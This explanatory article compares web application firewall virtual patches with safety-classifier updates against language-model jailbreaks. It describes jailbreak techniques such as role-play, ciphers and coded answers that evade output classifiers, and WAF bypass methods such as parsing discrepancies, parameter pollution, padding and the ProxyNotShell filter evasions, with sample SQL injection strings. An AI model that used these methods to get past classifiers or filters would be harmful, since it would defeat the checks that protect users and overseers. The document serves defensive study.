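# Virtual patching with web application firewalls compared with classifier updates against jailbreaks

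## What a virtual patch and a safety classifier do

A virtual patch is a filter rule that blocks attacks on a known flaw in a program without changing the program itself. Security teams mostly write these rules for web application firewalls (WAFs), which stand in front of a website and inspect visitors' requests. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do something similar. When someone finds a new way to get a model to give dangerous help, the company can update a separate system that screens the model's inputs and outputs, and leave the model unchanged for the time being.

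In both fields, a quick filter blocks attacks until a slower repair is ready. Web security has more than twenty years of experience with this arrangement and AI developers have only a few, so it would be useful to know how much of the older experience applies to AI, which depends on the details of the two mechanisms.

### Flaws, exploits and code fixes

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal a customer list. An exploit is an input, or a program that produces one, that takes advantage of the mistake. A code fix, or patch, changes the program to remove the mistake. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) treat patches and upgrades as the only responses that eliminate a vulnerability completely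 without removing functionality. An organization can also switch off the vulnerable feature, but then nobody can use it.

Code fixes take time. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on web security, and its *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* gives three common causes of delay. The developers may be busy with other projects. The faulty code may belong to a third party, so the site's owner cannot change it and has to wait for the vendor. Or the owner may have outsourced the development and must commission a new project to correct the code. Meanwhile, the risk tends to grow because public news of a flaw prompts attackers to write exploits for it.

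OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, which grew out of a 2011 summit, cites a Symantec report in which organizations took 55 days on average to patch their systems, while exploit code took 6 days to appear. It also reports that WhiteHat Security's customers took 138 days on average to fix one common type of web flaw. These figures are at least fifteen years old and come from companies that sell security products, so they are better read as orders of magnitude.

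Wang, Guo and colleagues (2004) explained why administrators hesitate to install a patch even when it is ready, in *Shield*, a Microsoft Research paper on stopping computer worms. Installing a patch usually means restarting a service or a whole machine. Vendors release patches in a hurry and bundle them with other changes, so a patch can break something else. Undoing it may require a backup copy of the entire application. Some administrators therefore wait until enough other people have installed the patch without trouble, and accept the risk of an attack until then.

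### Where virtual patching came from and how it works

Virtual patching began with the makers of intrusion-prevention systems, which monitor all kinds of network traffic and block known attacks. Messmer (2003), in *ISS hatches 'virtual patching' plan*, reported that Chris Klaus, chief technology officer of Internet Security Systems, used the name for a plan to link the company's products. A scanner would find machines with a newly announced weakness, and the company's intrusion-detection sensors would then act against attacks on those machines. Klaus said that "patching is unattainable" and that no Fortune 1000 company managed it across all its systems. Messmer noted that the product was still in testing and that it was unclear how well the idea would work in practice.

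IBM later bought the company, and IBM's product page *Virtual Patch technology* still describes protection for the time between a vulnerability's discovery and the manual installation of a patch. In *Pros and Cons of Virtual Patching*, the security writer Lenny Zeltser traces the term's spread from network products to databases and especially to WAFs.

OWASP defines a virtual patch as "a security policy enforcement layer" that prevents and reports attempts to exploit a known vulnerability. The layer analyzes each incoming request and intercepts malicious ones, so the attack fails without any change to the source code. A virtual patch targets one specific flaw that has already been found, whereas a WAF's general rules cover whole families of attack. OWASP stresses that a virtual patch does not replace a code fix. Different teams usually handle the two, and they can work at the same time.

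OWASP's method follows the usual practice for responding to security incidents and has six phases:

1. Preparation. The organization installs the filter, sets up full logging of requests and responses, subscribes to vendors' alerts and agrees on a fast approval route for new rules. The middle of a break-in is a bad time to propose buying a firewall.
2. Identification. Someone learns of the flaw, perhaps through the organization's own tests, a vendor's warning or a public announcement. In the most urgent case the news comes from an attack already in progress.
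3. Analysis. The team works out which versions and settings the flaw affects, collects any published exploit code and decides whether a filter can deal with this kind of flaw at all. OWASP considers the method best suited to injection flaws, where an attacker smuggles commands into a field meant for data.
4. Virtual patch creation. The team writes the rule with two aims in view, never to block a legitimate request (a false positive) and never to miss an attack (a false negative). OWASP accepts that a rule may fall short of both.
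5. Implementation and testing. The new rule runs in a log-only setting at first, and the people who found the flaw try to exploit it again. If they get through, the team goes back to the analysis.
6. Recovery and follow-up. The team enters the rule in its records and checks from time to time whether a code fix has made it unnecessary.

In log-only testing, the WAF applies the new rule to live traffic and records every request the rule would have blocked, but lets them all through. The team can then search the log for requests from ordinary customers, but attacks also get through during the trial. Wang and colleagues proposed testing their own filters without that drawback, by replaying a long recording of past network traffic and checking whether the filter lets it all pass. Both tests are possible because a filter acts only on traffic, whereas a change to the program's code can have side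 effects anywhere in the program.

Follow-up is the easiest phase to neglect. Zeltser warns that an organization with a virtual patch has little incentive to fix the underlying code, even though the patch's protection is incomplete. OWASP adds that many people keep their virtual patches because the filter identifies and logs attacks better than the application does.

### One flaw and two ways to block it

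OWASP's worked example concerns a shopping-cart plugin for WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. One of the plugin's scripts, exportsubscribers.php, takes a parameter named reqID from the web address, which ordinarily ends in something like `reqID=7`. The script uses this value in a database query without cleaning it first. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker supplies code in SQL, the language of database queries, where the program expects plain data.

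Suppose the script builds its query by pasting the value between two quotation marks, as in `WHERE id = '7'`. The exploit in the public advisory replaces the number with `1' or 1='1`, so the condition becomes `WHERE id = '1' or 1='1'`. The attacker's first quotation mark closes the value early, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every record, and the database returns them all.

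A denylist rule describes bad input and lets everything else pass. OWASP wrote its example for ModSecurity, an open-source WAF. Without its rule number, log message, full path and some of its options, the rule comes to two lines:

```
SecRule REQUEST_URI "@contains /exportsubscribers.php" "chain,t:urlDecodeUni,t:lowercase,block"
    SecRule ARGS:/reqID/ "@pm '"
```

Every such rule has up to four parts, according to *Making Rules*, the documentation for Core Rule Set, a free collection of ModSecurity rules: where to look, what counts as a match, how to transform the text before comparing it, and what to do after a match. The opening line checks whether the requested address (`REQUEST_URI`) contains the path of the faulty script. The parts that begin with `t:` are transformations, which decode the address and put it into lower case before the comparison so that an attacker cannot evade the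 rule by writing the path in capitals or encoded characters. The WAF transforms a copy and leaves the raw request unaltered, according to the ModSecurity manual reproduced by AskApache. The word `chain` ties the opening line to the indented one, so the WAF blocks the request only if both match. The indented line checks whether the value of reqID contains a single quotation mark, as it does in the advisory's exploit but not in `reqID=7`.

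An allowlist rule works the other way round. It describes valid input and blocks the rest. The reqID parameter should hold only whole numbers, so OWASP wrote two rules, each of which begins with the same check of the address and continues with one of these lines:

```
SecRule &ARGS:/reqID/ "!@eq 1"
SecRule ARGS:/reqID/ "!@rx ^[0-9]+$"
```

In `&ARGS:/reqID/`, the ampersand counts the parameters whose names match the pattern between the slashes. The manual's section on variables, also at AskApache, describes both features. `@eq 1` checks whether the count equals one, and the exclamation mark reverses the test, so the WAF blocks any request to this script that has no reqID or more than one. Duplicates are dangerous because the filter and the application may handle them differently, which is one form of what security researchers call a parsing discrepancy.

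The other line checks the value itself. The pattern `^[0-9]+$` matches a value made up of one or more digits and nothing else. The exclamation mark in front reverses the match, so the rule fires on any other value, and a single letter, space or quotation mark is enough to block the request.

The denylist rule is quicker to write because the advisory contains all the information needed. Whoever writes the rule can find the quotation mark in the exploit and block it. The allowlist rule requires knowing what legitimate requests look like, which is one reason OWASP asks for full logging in the preparation phase. OWASP still accepts the quick rule because it prefers half the protection in ten minutes to all of it in two days.

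But a similar exploit can work without a quotation mark. If the script had pasted the number into its query without quotation marks, as programs often do with numeric fields, an attacker could have sent `1 or 1=1` to the same effect. The denylist rule would let that string pass because it contains no quotation mark. The allowlist rule would block it because of the space after the first digit, even if the rule's author had not anticipated the attack.

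An allowlist requires somebody to establish the correct format of every field and update the rules as the site changes. OWASP considers this impractical to do by hand for large or fast-changing sites, but the work is manageable for a single field that an alert has already identified. Even then, the rule protects only one address. Zeltser points out that another page may use the same faulty code, and neither of OWASP's reqID rules would check a request to that page because their opening lines would not match it.

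### Rules that match one exploit only

The quickest rule to write blocks only exact copies of the exploit. OWASP warns against this, using the example of a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant a script in a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. A tester proves such a flaw by planting a harmless script that displays "XSS Test". A rule that blocks that exact text would stop the tester's script but hardly any attackers' scripts.

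Core Rule Set's documentation shows how attackers can keep evading a rule as its author revises it. A rule that blocks `<script>` fails against `<sCript>`, so the author has the rule convert input to lower case. The attacker then inserts a space before the closing bracket, and the author has the rule remove spaces. Next, the attacker writes some of the characters as HTML codes, which a browser may turn back into ordinary text, and the author adds a decoding step. The documentation calls this a constant battle and recommends allowlists wherever possible.

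A narrow rule can miss attacks and also flag harmless requests. OWASP's older paper examines a published detection rule for a flaw in Cacti, a program that graphs network activity. The rule fired if a request went to the vulnerable script and contained the SQL keywords "union" and "select". It missed injections that used neither keyword, and attacks placed in the body of the request instead of its address. It also matched harmless words such as "Reunion" and "Selection". OWASP says administrators often have to turn off such rules.

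The remedy is to write a rule that describes the flaw instead of the exploit, and OWASP's older paper gives a procedure for doing so. The rule writer takes a working exploit and varies its strings, lengths, encoding and white space one at a time. If the attack still works with an element set at random, the rule writer drops that element. The remaining elements are the conditions that any successful attack through that route must meet, so a rule built on them misses none of those attacks. The rule writer then looks for one condition that never occurs in normal traffic. If there is one, the rule also has no false positives.

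Wang and colleagues had the same goal for their filters, which they called "vulnerability-specific, exploit-generic". Their simplest example blocks the Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's SQL Server by sending it a message too long for the memory set aside to hold it. The filter drops any message to the relevant port that exceeds the legal length. Rewriting the worm doesn't help the attacker, because a message short enough to pass the filter can't trigger the flaw. Few flaws can be filtered this simply, and O'Reilly's *Virtual Patching*, a chapter from a handbook on defending web applications, says that for more complicated flaws a virtual patch can at best detect attempts to exploit them.

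### Classifiers around a language model

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting it on many examples until a refusal becomes its likely response. They can't correct a single line of code to stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets the model to help anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, while others put it in a cipher or scatter its words through program code. A universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests, so its user doesn't need a new technique for each question.

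A safety classifier is a separate system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks whether a text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The input classifier checks the user's prompt before the model answers. The output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the model produces it, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a set limit. To train both, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language, and had a language model generate examples of each.

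The same researchers measured what each layer adds, using a random sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack an early version of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, and a model trained to refuse did so for about 14%. Adding an input classifier to the trained model cut the figure to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The drop from 16% to 14% probably understates the effect of refusal training, because the attackers knew they faced classifiers and many had reworded their questions until little in them looked harmful. This rewording also explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers.

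An output classifier that receives only the answer can miss harmful content, because an attacker can ask for the answer in a private code that makes sense only next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt.

OWASP's reqID rules either match a request or do not. A classifier gives each text a score, and the developer blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. The scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, since a chemistry student and a poisoner may use many of the same words. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Only a classifier that separates the two groups of scores better can catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests.

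Sharma and colleagues' prototype prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Besides changing the threshold, the researchers had enlarged the list of permitted topics, improved the training data, and narrowed the coverage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical weapons alone. The 0.38-point figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

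To set the later version's thresholds, the researchers first limited how many harmless requests it could wrongly flag, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. OWASP's older paper also ranks avoiding false positives, "always the top priority", above catching every attack, "a high priority".

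Log-only testing also has a counterpart, which AI developers call shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes any real attacks, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of requests.

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak can retrain the main model or update the classifier. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for updating the classifier without changing the main model. The developer takes a few observed examples of the jailbreak and has a language model write many variants of them. The developer then trains the input classifier on the variants together with harmless requests, and resets the threshold so that the system refuses no more than it did before.

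### The proposed correspondence

Some AI researchers already use the vocabulary of web security. Sharma and colleagues recommend rapid response to jailbreaks for "vulnerability patching". Spelled out, the comparison has three rows:

| Web security | AI | What they have in common | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Jailbreak | Outsiders can use it until somebody acts | A flaw sits in particular code; a jailbreak is a technique |
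| WAF rule | Classifier update | It blocks attacks and leaves the system behind it unchanged | A rule tests a written condition; a classifier learns from examples and gives a score |
| Code fix | Retraining | It changes the system itself | A code fix can remove the flaw; retraining makes refusal more likely |

This correspondence is a hypothesis, and the top row is perhaps the weakest. A jailbreak resembles an exploit more than a flaw. The flaw would be whatever in the model lets the technique work, and nobody can point to that as they can point to the script that mishandles reqID. A classifier update made in response to a single jailbreak could therefore be the kind of exploit-specific rule that OWASP warns against. Peng and colleagues hope to avoid this by training on variants, so that a handful of examples is enough to block a whole class of attacks. Experiments are needed to test whether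 that works.

There is also no obvious AI equivalent of the allowlist. Valid input for reqID is a string of digits, while valid input for a chatbot is nearly anything a person might want to say. The list of permitted topics in Anthropic's constitution is there to keep the classifier from refusing too much, whereas OWASP's allowlist blocks whatever is not on it. If classifiers can only work like denylists, AI developers should expect the long cycle of evasion and correction that Core Rule Set describes, with less chance of ending it by a stricter rule.

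We test the hypothesis on four cases from web security and four from AI. For each, we can ask how soon the filter arrived, how often attackers got past it, what it cost to maintain, and whether anyone fixed the underlying weakness.

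## Four tests of how often web application firewalls are bypassed

A correct rule can still miss an attack if the firewall parses the request differently from the application behind it. Suppose an online shop has a rule that blocks any color containing a comma, and a visitor sends `color=red&color=blue`. The firewall checks the two values separately, finds no comma in either and lets the request through. But ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, joins repeated parameters with a comma, so the application receives `red,blue`, which the rule is meant to block.

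This is a parsing discrepancy. Parsing splits a request into its parts, and a WAF can apply its rules only to the parts it has found. *The HTTP Garden* (2024), a study of programs that handle the web's HTTP protocol, reports "substantial parsing discrepancies" between nearly all pairs of them. The HTTP/1.1 standard requires only senders to follow its formal grammar, so each server's developers choose how the server treats malformed messages.

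Several groups have recently tried to measure how often attacks get past WAFs, whether through parsing discrepancies or by other means. Their results range from under 1% to 94%, largely because the groups count different things.

### Searching for discrepancies automatically

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) used a fuzzer, a program that generates many odd inputs to find ones a system mishandles. They began with simple attacks that every WAF blocked. The fuzzer kept each attack unchanged but altered the rest of the request, including the headers, the line breaks and the markers between form fields. It sent 373,670 requests through five WAFs on their default settings to small applications built with popular web frameworks.

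The researchers counted a request as a bypass only if it got past the WAF and the framework then extracted the attack intact. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted, including many too garbled for any framework to read. The researchers also discarded any request that contained more alterations than it needed. This left 1,207 bypasses, of which 557 used JSON, 351 used multipart forms and 299 used XML, three common formats for sending data to a website. They counted a trick once for each pair of WAF and framework it worked on. The 1,207 bypasses fall into 24 classes by technique.

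In a multipart form, the sender chooses the string that separates one field from the next. In one of the multipart tricks, for example, the researchers sent requests that specified this string in two conflicting ways. The WAF used one version and found only a harmless field, while the framework used the other and found the attack.

The fuzzer found bypasses for Cloudflare's WAF, Microsoft's Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity. The paper's abstract also lists Amazon's AWS WAF, but its results table and later text report no successful bypasses of that product. Google treated the report as a top-priority vulnerability and paid a reward. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity and Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses that affected them, and Microsoft was already moving customers to a newer rule set that closes the gaps.

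A weakness in multipart parsing matters only on websites that accept multipart forms. To find out how many do, Akhavani and colleagues collected the "forgot password" pages of 100 popular sites and excluded about half, for instance because the page wasn't in English or a CAPTCHA appeared. Only two of the remaining sites used the multipart format, while more than two-thirds used the plain format that browsers send by default. When the researchers converted those requests to multipart, over 90% of sites responded in the same way, so an attacker could probably switch formats. That figure comes from about 50 sites at most, though, and because the researchers sent no attacks, it doesn't show how many sites have a firewall that attackers can bypass.

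The researchers propose correcting how requests are parsed instead of adding rules. Their prototype, HTTP-Normalizer, sits in front of the WAF and parses multipart requests strictly according to the standard. It rejects nonconforming requests and rewrites the rest in a uniform format, so that the WAF and the application parse them the same way. The researchers tested it on 63 bypasses from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote eight, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. One change to the parser thus stopped bypasses from all 12 classes, but it might also reject nonconforming requests from legitimate software. The researchers checked it only against valid messages from the test suites of three programs, which probably follow the standard more closely than real traffic does.

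### One technique against 17 configurations

Sending repeated parameters, as in the shop example, is called parameter pollution. Mendes (2025), in *Bypassing WAFs for Fun and JS Injection with Parameter Pollution*, tested it for Ethiack, which sells automated penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems). Ethiack's software had found a cross-site scripting flaw in a client's ASP.NET application, but a strict WAF blocked the usual exploits. The testers split their code across several parameters with the same name, and ASP.NET joined the pieces after they passed the WAF.

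Mendes then tried three handwritten payloads on 17 WAF configurations (a payload is the part of a request that carries the attack). The simplest put the whole attack in one parameter and got past three configurations, or 17.6%. A version with parameter pollution and some disguise got past nine. The most complex got past 12, or 70.6%. The 17.6% is a baseline for an undisguised attack. Parameter pollution accounts for only part of the rise, because the later payloads also hid their commands.

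The 17 configurations cover only nine products. Five of the configurations are AWS WAF with different rule sets, and three are open-appsec, a WAF based on machine learning, at different sensitivity settings. The most complex payload got past every tested configuration of six products and no configuration of the other three.

Ethiack next gave its AI agent the five configurations that had blocked all three payloads. The agent got past Azure WAF with a short payload that exploited a difference in how the WAF and the browser read certain punctuation. It also got past all three settings of open-appsec, but failed against Google Cloud Armor. Together, the three payloads and the agent bypassed 16 of 17 configurations, which is the 94% reported by the trade publication SC Media UK.

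The open-appsec test most resembles the situation of an AI developer with a safety classifier, because open-appsec also judges inputs with a trained model. The agent bypassed one of the product's settings in 30 seconds. The testers then generated enough traffic for the WAF to start blocking the agent's payload, and the agent almost instantly found a variant that replaced one command with another. Mendes used the product's basic model, which had processed little traffic from the site it was protecting, so a longer training period might have made it harder to bypass.

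AWS WAF was the only product to withstand the fuzzer in *WAFFLED*, but all five of its configurations failed against Ethiack's more complex payloads. Akhavani and colleagues started with attacks that the rules recognized and then disguised the surrounding request, whereas Ethiack's simplest payload got past Amazon's own rule set without needing a disguise or a parsing discrepancy. Amazon's WAF may well parse requests carefully but have rules that miss many attacks. The rule sets also differed, because the *WAFFLED* team had added an edition of Core Rule Set to Amazon's own.

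### How many known flaws get past the default rules

*Beat the Bypass*, a study by the security company Miggo, examines whether WAFs already block attacks on a new vulnerability when administrators learn of it. The study uses a sample of more than 360 CVEs, which are entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. Miggo chose them for the severity of their impact, the popularity of the affected software and the availability of tools to exploit them. They date from January 2024 to October 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *Default WAF Rules Inadequate Against Major CVE Exploits*, a summary of press coverage.

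Exploits for 52% of these vulnerabilities got past the default rules of leading WAFs. Miggo expects the share to be higher in practice because real attackers vary their payloads. The company also reports a figure of about 91% for rules that AI tailored to each vulnerability and the affected application, but it describes this figure in two ways. In one description, WAFs with the tailored rules blocked 91% of all the vulnerabilities, up from 48%. In the other, tailored rules can stop about 91% of the vulnerabilities that got past the default ones, which would bring the total to about 95%. In both cases, most of the failures came from missing rules, not from flaws that a WAF can't filter.

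Miggo also found that leading vendors take 41 days on average to publish a rule for a specific CVE, while attackers develop exploits within hours. Miggo's *The $6M Exposure Gap* measures the 41 days from when someone discloses the CVE or publishes an exploit for it, and puts a traditional patch cycle at about 30 days. If both averages are right, customers will often have installed the code fix before the vendor's rule arrives, so the rule will not have protected them in the meantime.

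The 41-day average matters less to a team that writes its own rules, as OWASP's method assumes. Vendors may also respond much faster than average to the flaws that worry people most. Miggo notes that they were quicker with React2Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2025, though bypasses soon followed.

Miggo has a commercial interest in these results. It sells WAF Copilot, which writes tailored rules of the kind the study recommends, and AWS lists a set of Miggo's rules for sale to users of its WAF. *RuleForge* (2026) provides some outside support for the idea that AI can speed up rule writing. It describes a system that uses a language model to draft five candidate rules for each CVE, validates them and takes corrections from security engineers. But its rules label suspicious events in logs rather than block traffic. Rules that block traffic need more testing, because a mistake turns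 away a customer instead of wasting an analyst's time.

### Detection rates beside false positives

None of the bypass figures above accounts for false positives. A WAF that blocked every request would have had no bypasses in these tests, but it would also have made the website unusable.

The WAF Comparison Project measures both. The security company Check Point makes open-appsec and runs the project, which it published as open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* and, under its own brand, as Check Point's *WAF Comparison Project, 2026* (2026). In December 2025 the testers sent each product 1,040,242 legitimate requests, recorded while they browsed 692 real websites, and 74,284 malicious payloads from public collections. (Check Point's edition also gives the second number as 73,924.) They mostly left the products on default settings. These are the main results:

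| Product | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| open-appsec, default | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.9% | 25.4% |
| Microsoft Azure WAF | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| ModSecurity with Core Rule Set 4.20 | 92.3% | 18.6% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, default | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Google Cloud Armor | 91.0% | 57.0% |
| AWS WAF, Amazon's rules | 79.9% | 6.0% |
| F5 BIG-IP Advanced WAF | 79.0% | 2.9% |
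| Fortinet FortiAppSec | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Cloudflare WAF | 63.5% | 0.06% |
| Barracuda WAF | 34.3% | 18.2% |

In the two F5 NGINX App Protect rows, moving from the default to the strict policy cut the share of missed attacks from 9.0% to 2.1% but increased the share of legitimate requests blocked almost ninefold.

The table also gives reason to doubt Google Cloud Armor's success against Ethiack's agent. Mendes had set all its rules to maximum sensitivity, but even at the lower setting Check Point's testers used, it blocked more than half of the legitimate requests. Few websites could run it at maximum sensitivity without adding many exceptions, and each exception could let an attacker through. The fuzzer in *WAFFLED* got past Cloud Armor at its lowest sensitivity.

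Check Point ranks the products by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks blocked and the share of legitimate requests allowed. The default F5 NGINX policy scores 94.1% and Cloudflare 81.7%. But on a site with a million legitimate requests a day, the F5 policy would block about 28,700 of them and Cloudflare's rules about 600. A large shop might reasonably prefer Cloudflare's rules despite their lower detection rate, because false positives block customers every day and most sites get far more customers than attackers.

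The project also tested padding, in which an attacker puts so much junk data before the attack that the WAF reaches its inspection limit first. As in a parsing discrepancy, the WAF and the application process the request differently, because the application reads all of it and the WAF only the beginning. According to open-appsec, Cloudflare, Fortinet, ModSecurity and all the F5 products let oversized requests through, while Azure, AWS and Barracuda blocked them, including legitimate ones. Only open-appsec and Google Cloud Armor inspected the full request. But when Cloudflare tried to raise its inspection limit to one megabyte for all customers in December 2025, false positives surged and the company abandoned the automatic change.

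### Who ran the tests

Check Point's product came first in the company's own comparison for the third year in a row. The company has published its data and testing tool, which is more than many vendors offer, so anyone can repeat the measurements. But Check Point still had the advantage of choosing the test. A machine-learning product can do very well on familiar public payloads and less well on new ones, and Ethiack's agent took only seconds to find a payload that open-appsec missed.

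Check Point's competitor Imperva warns in *Evaluating the Security Efficacy of Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)* that vendors' benchmarks can have methodological biases, and gives "a recent WAF comparison project" as an example. Imperva has reason to object, since its cloud WAF blocked only 12% of attacks in Check Point's previous test. In December 2025, Imperva's service began answering all the testers' requests, including harmless ones, with a redirect to a nonexistent address. open-appsec interprets this as a deliberate block on its testing tool and kept Imperva's old score.

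SecureIQLab, an outside laboratory, got a very different result. Thales' *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2026) announces that Imperva, which Thales owns, scored 100% for security and had no false positives. The group's average security score was 86.8%, according to Futurum's *F5’s Leadership in Cloud WAAP*. The testing-standards body AMTSO records in *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) that Check Point also took part. Thales was publicizing a result that favored its own product, and vendors commission some third-party comparisons. Akamai's *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025), which compares Akamai with three rivals, discloses that Akamai commissioned it.

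A score that moves from 12% to 100% between tests is a poor measure of the product, so the rankings deserve little trust. The result for ModSecurity is more credible because an academic study found a fairly similar miss rate. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) describes a test in which a commercial scanner sent 901 SQL injection inputs to a practice application behind ModSecurity, with Core Rule Set on its default setting. The WAF missed 109, or 12.1%, compared with 7.7% of all attacks in Check Point's test. The researchers were presenting a rival system, which detected more, but they had no WAF to sell. Because the two tests used different attacks, they support at most a rough estimate that ModSecurity's default rules miss roughly a tenth of well-known attacks.

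### Four different denominators

It would be convenient to combine these results into a single bypass rate, but each test counted something else:

| Test | What the result counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Akhavani and colleagues | Different bypasses found, for each pair of WAF and framework | 1,207 |
| Mendes | Share of 17 configurations that a given payload got past | 17.6% to 70.6% |
| Miggo | Share of 360+ vulnerabilities whose exploits got past default rules | 52% |
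| open-appsec | Share of about 74,000 payloads that a product let through | 0.4% to 66% |

The 1,207 bypasses can't be turned into a useful bypass rate. Dividing them by the 373,670 requests gives 0.3%, but that figure mostly reflects how the fuzzer generated its inputs. The number of bypasses found also depends on how hard people look. OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program* (2023) describes two attempts by Core Rule Set's developers to pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The first produced no reports. The second, which lasted three weeks in spring 2022, produced an "avalanche of reports", although the rules had not suddenly become worse. The repairs took so long that the author sometimes feared they would kill the project.

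The share of configurations bypassed and the share of requests let through can differ widely for the same product. On its default setting, open-appsec let through 0.4% of the payloads in Check Point's test, yet Ethiack's agent got past every open-appsec setting it tried. Both results can be accurate. A low miss rate helps a site against automated scanners, which send the same known payloads to everyone, but it helps little against a patient attacker, who can keep trying until one payload works and then reuse it.

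Miggo's 52% gives every vulnerability the same weight, however often attackers exploit it. Miggo's figure, Ethiack's 70.6% and the 36.5% of payloads that Cloudflare missed are percentages of different things, so their average of 53% has no meaning.

### Generic rules and virtual patches

Most of these figures measure generic rules, not virtual patches. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) illustrates the difference, announcing on March 30 three generic rules against parameter pollution and one rule for a specific authentication flaw in Fortinet's products. *WAFFLED* and Ethiack tested generic protection. Check Point mostly did too, although some of its payloads targeted Log4Shell and Shellshock, two well-known flaws for which vendors have had years to write rules. Miggo's 52% also measures default rules. Only its 91% measures rules written for particular flaws, and Miggo sells such rules.

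A virtual patch could do considerably better than a generic rule because it can be strict about one field without affecting the rest of the site. OWASP's allowlist for reqID, the numeric parameter in the WordPress plugin, blocks any request with more than one reqID, so parameter pollution would fail even if each value looked harmless.

The allowlist still depends on the WAF's parser. If the plugin accepted reqID from a multipart form, an attacker could send a form with two conflicting separators. The WAF might find a single reqID with the value 7 and let the request through, while the plugin read a different reqID that contained the attack. A stricter rule would not help, because the WAF would never have checked the value that reached the database.

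## The Exchange Server filter of 2022 and the attacks that got round it

In autumn 2022, Microsoft issued a virtual patch for Exchange Server and revised the patch three times in a week. Organizations use Exchange Server to run email on their own machines instead of in Microsoft's cloud. On September 28, the Vietnamese security company GTSC warned that attackers were breaking into Exchange servers through two previously unknown flaws. The servers GTSC had examined already had the latest updates, so administrators had nothing to install.

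According to CERT-EU's *New Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2022), GTSC had reported the flaws about three weeks earlier through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors. Few attackers seem to have known about the flaws by then. Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks using the Exchange vulnerabilities CVE-2022-41040 and CVE-2022-41082* (2022) reports fewer than 10 affected organizations and attributes the attacks to a single, probably state-sponsored group.

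The security researcher Kevin Beaumont named the pair of flaws ProxyNotShell because they resembled ProxyShell, an Exchange attack from 2021. An Exchange server has a front end, which receives all outside connections, and a back end, which carries out the requests. The attacker first logs in with an email account and sends a request with a misleading web address to Autodiscover, the service that tells email programs about the server. The first flaw, CVE-2022-41040, causes the front end to forward the request to Remote PowerShell, a back-end service for controlling the server by typed commands. The second flaw, CVE-2022-41082, then lets the attacker run their own commands on the server.

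### The rule and its three revisions

Microsoft issued its rule on September 30, two days after GTSC's warning. The rule was for URL Rewrite, which the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Zero-day Vulnerabilities Affecting Microsoft Exchange Server* (2022) describes as a module of IIS, Microsoft's web server. URL Rewrite did the same job here as a commercial WAF, comparing the address of each request with a pattern and dropping the connection if they matched, without changing the faulty code.

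The first pattern, from GTSC, required the text "autodiscover.json", an @ sign and the word "Powershell", in that order. By October 3 a researcher known as Jang had shown that the attack also worked without the @ sign, which let it get past the filter, as BornCity's *Microsoft's 0-day protection bypassed, new assessments* (2022) explains. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, called the block "unnecessarily precise, and therefore insufficient", according to The Hacker News' *Mitigation for Exchange Zero-Days* (2022). GTSC had fitted the rule too closely to the exploit it had seen, and OWASP's procedure of varying an exploit one element at a time would probably have exposed the mistake.

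On October 4, Microsoft adopted the wider pattern that Jang had suggested, `.*autodiscover\.json.*Powershell.*`, in which each `.*` stands for any run of characters. It lasted about a day. Dormann pointed out that an attacker could replace letters in the address with percent codes, such as %61 for the letter a, as BornCity's *Exchange Server* (2022) reported. The rule checked the address without decoding it and found no match, but Exchange decoded it and acted on the request. This is a simple parsing discrepancy, and OWASP's rules for the reqID parameter include a decoding step to prevent it.

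Microsoft revised the rule again on October 5 and October 7. The final version decodes the address before the comparison and uses this pattern:

```
(?=.*autodiscover)(?=.*powershell)
```

A reader explained in a comment on Microsoft Tech Community (2022) that each pair of parentheses is a separate test. The server drops the connection if both words appear anywhere in the address, in either order.

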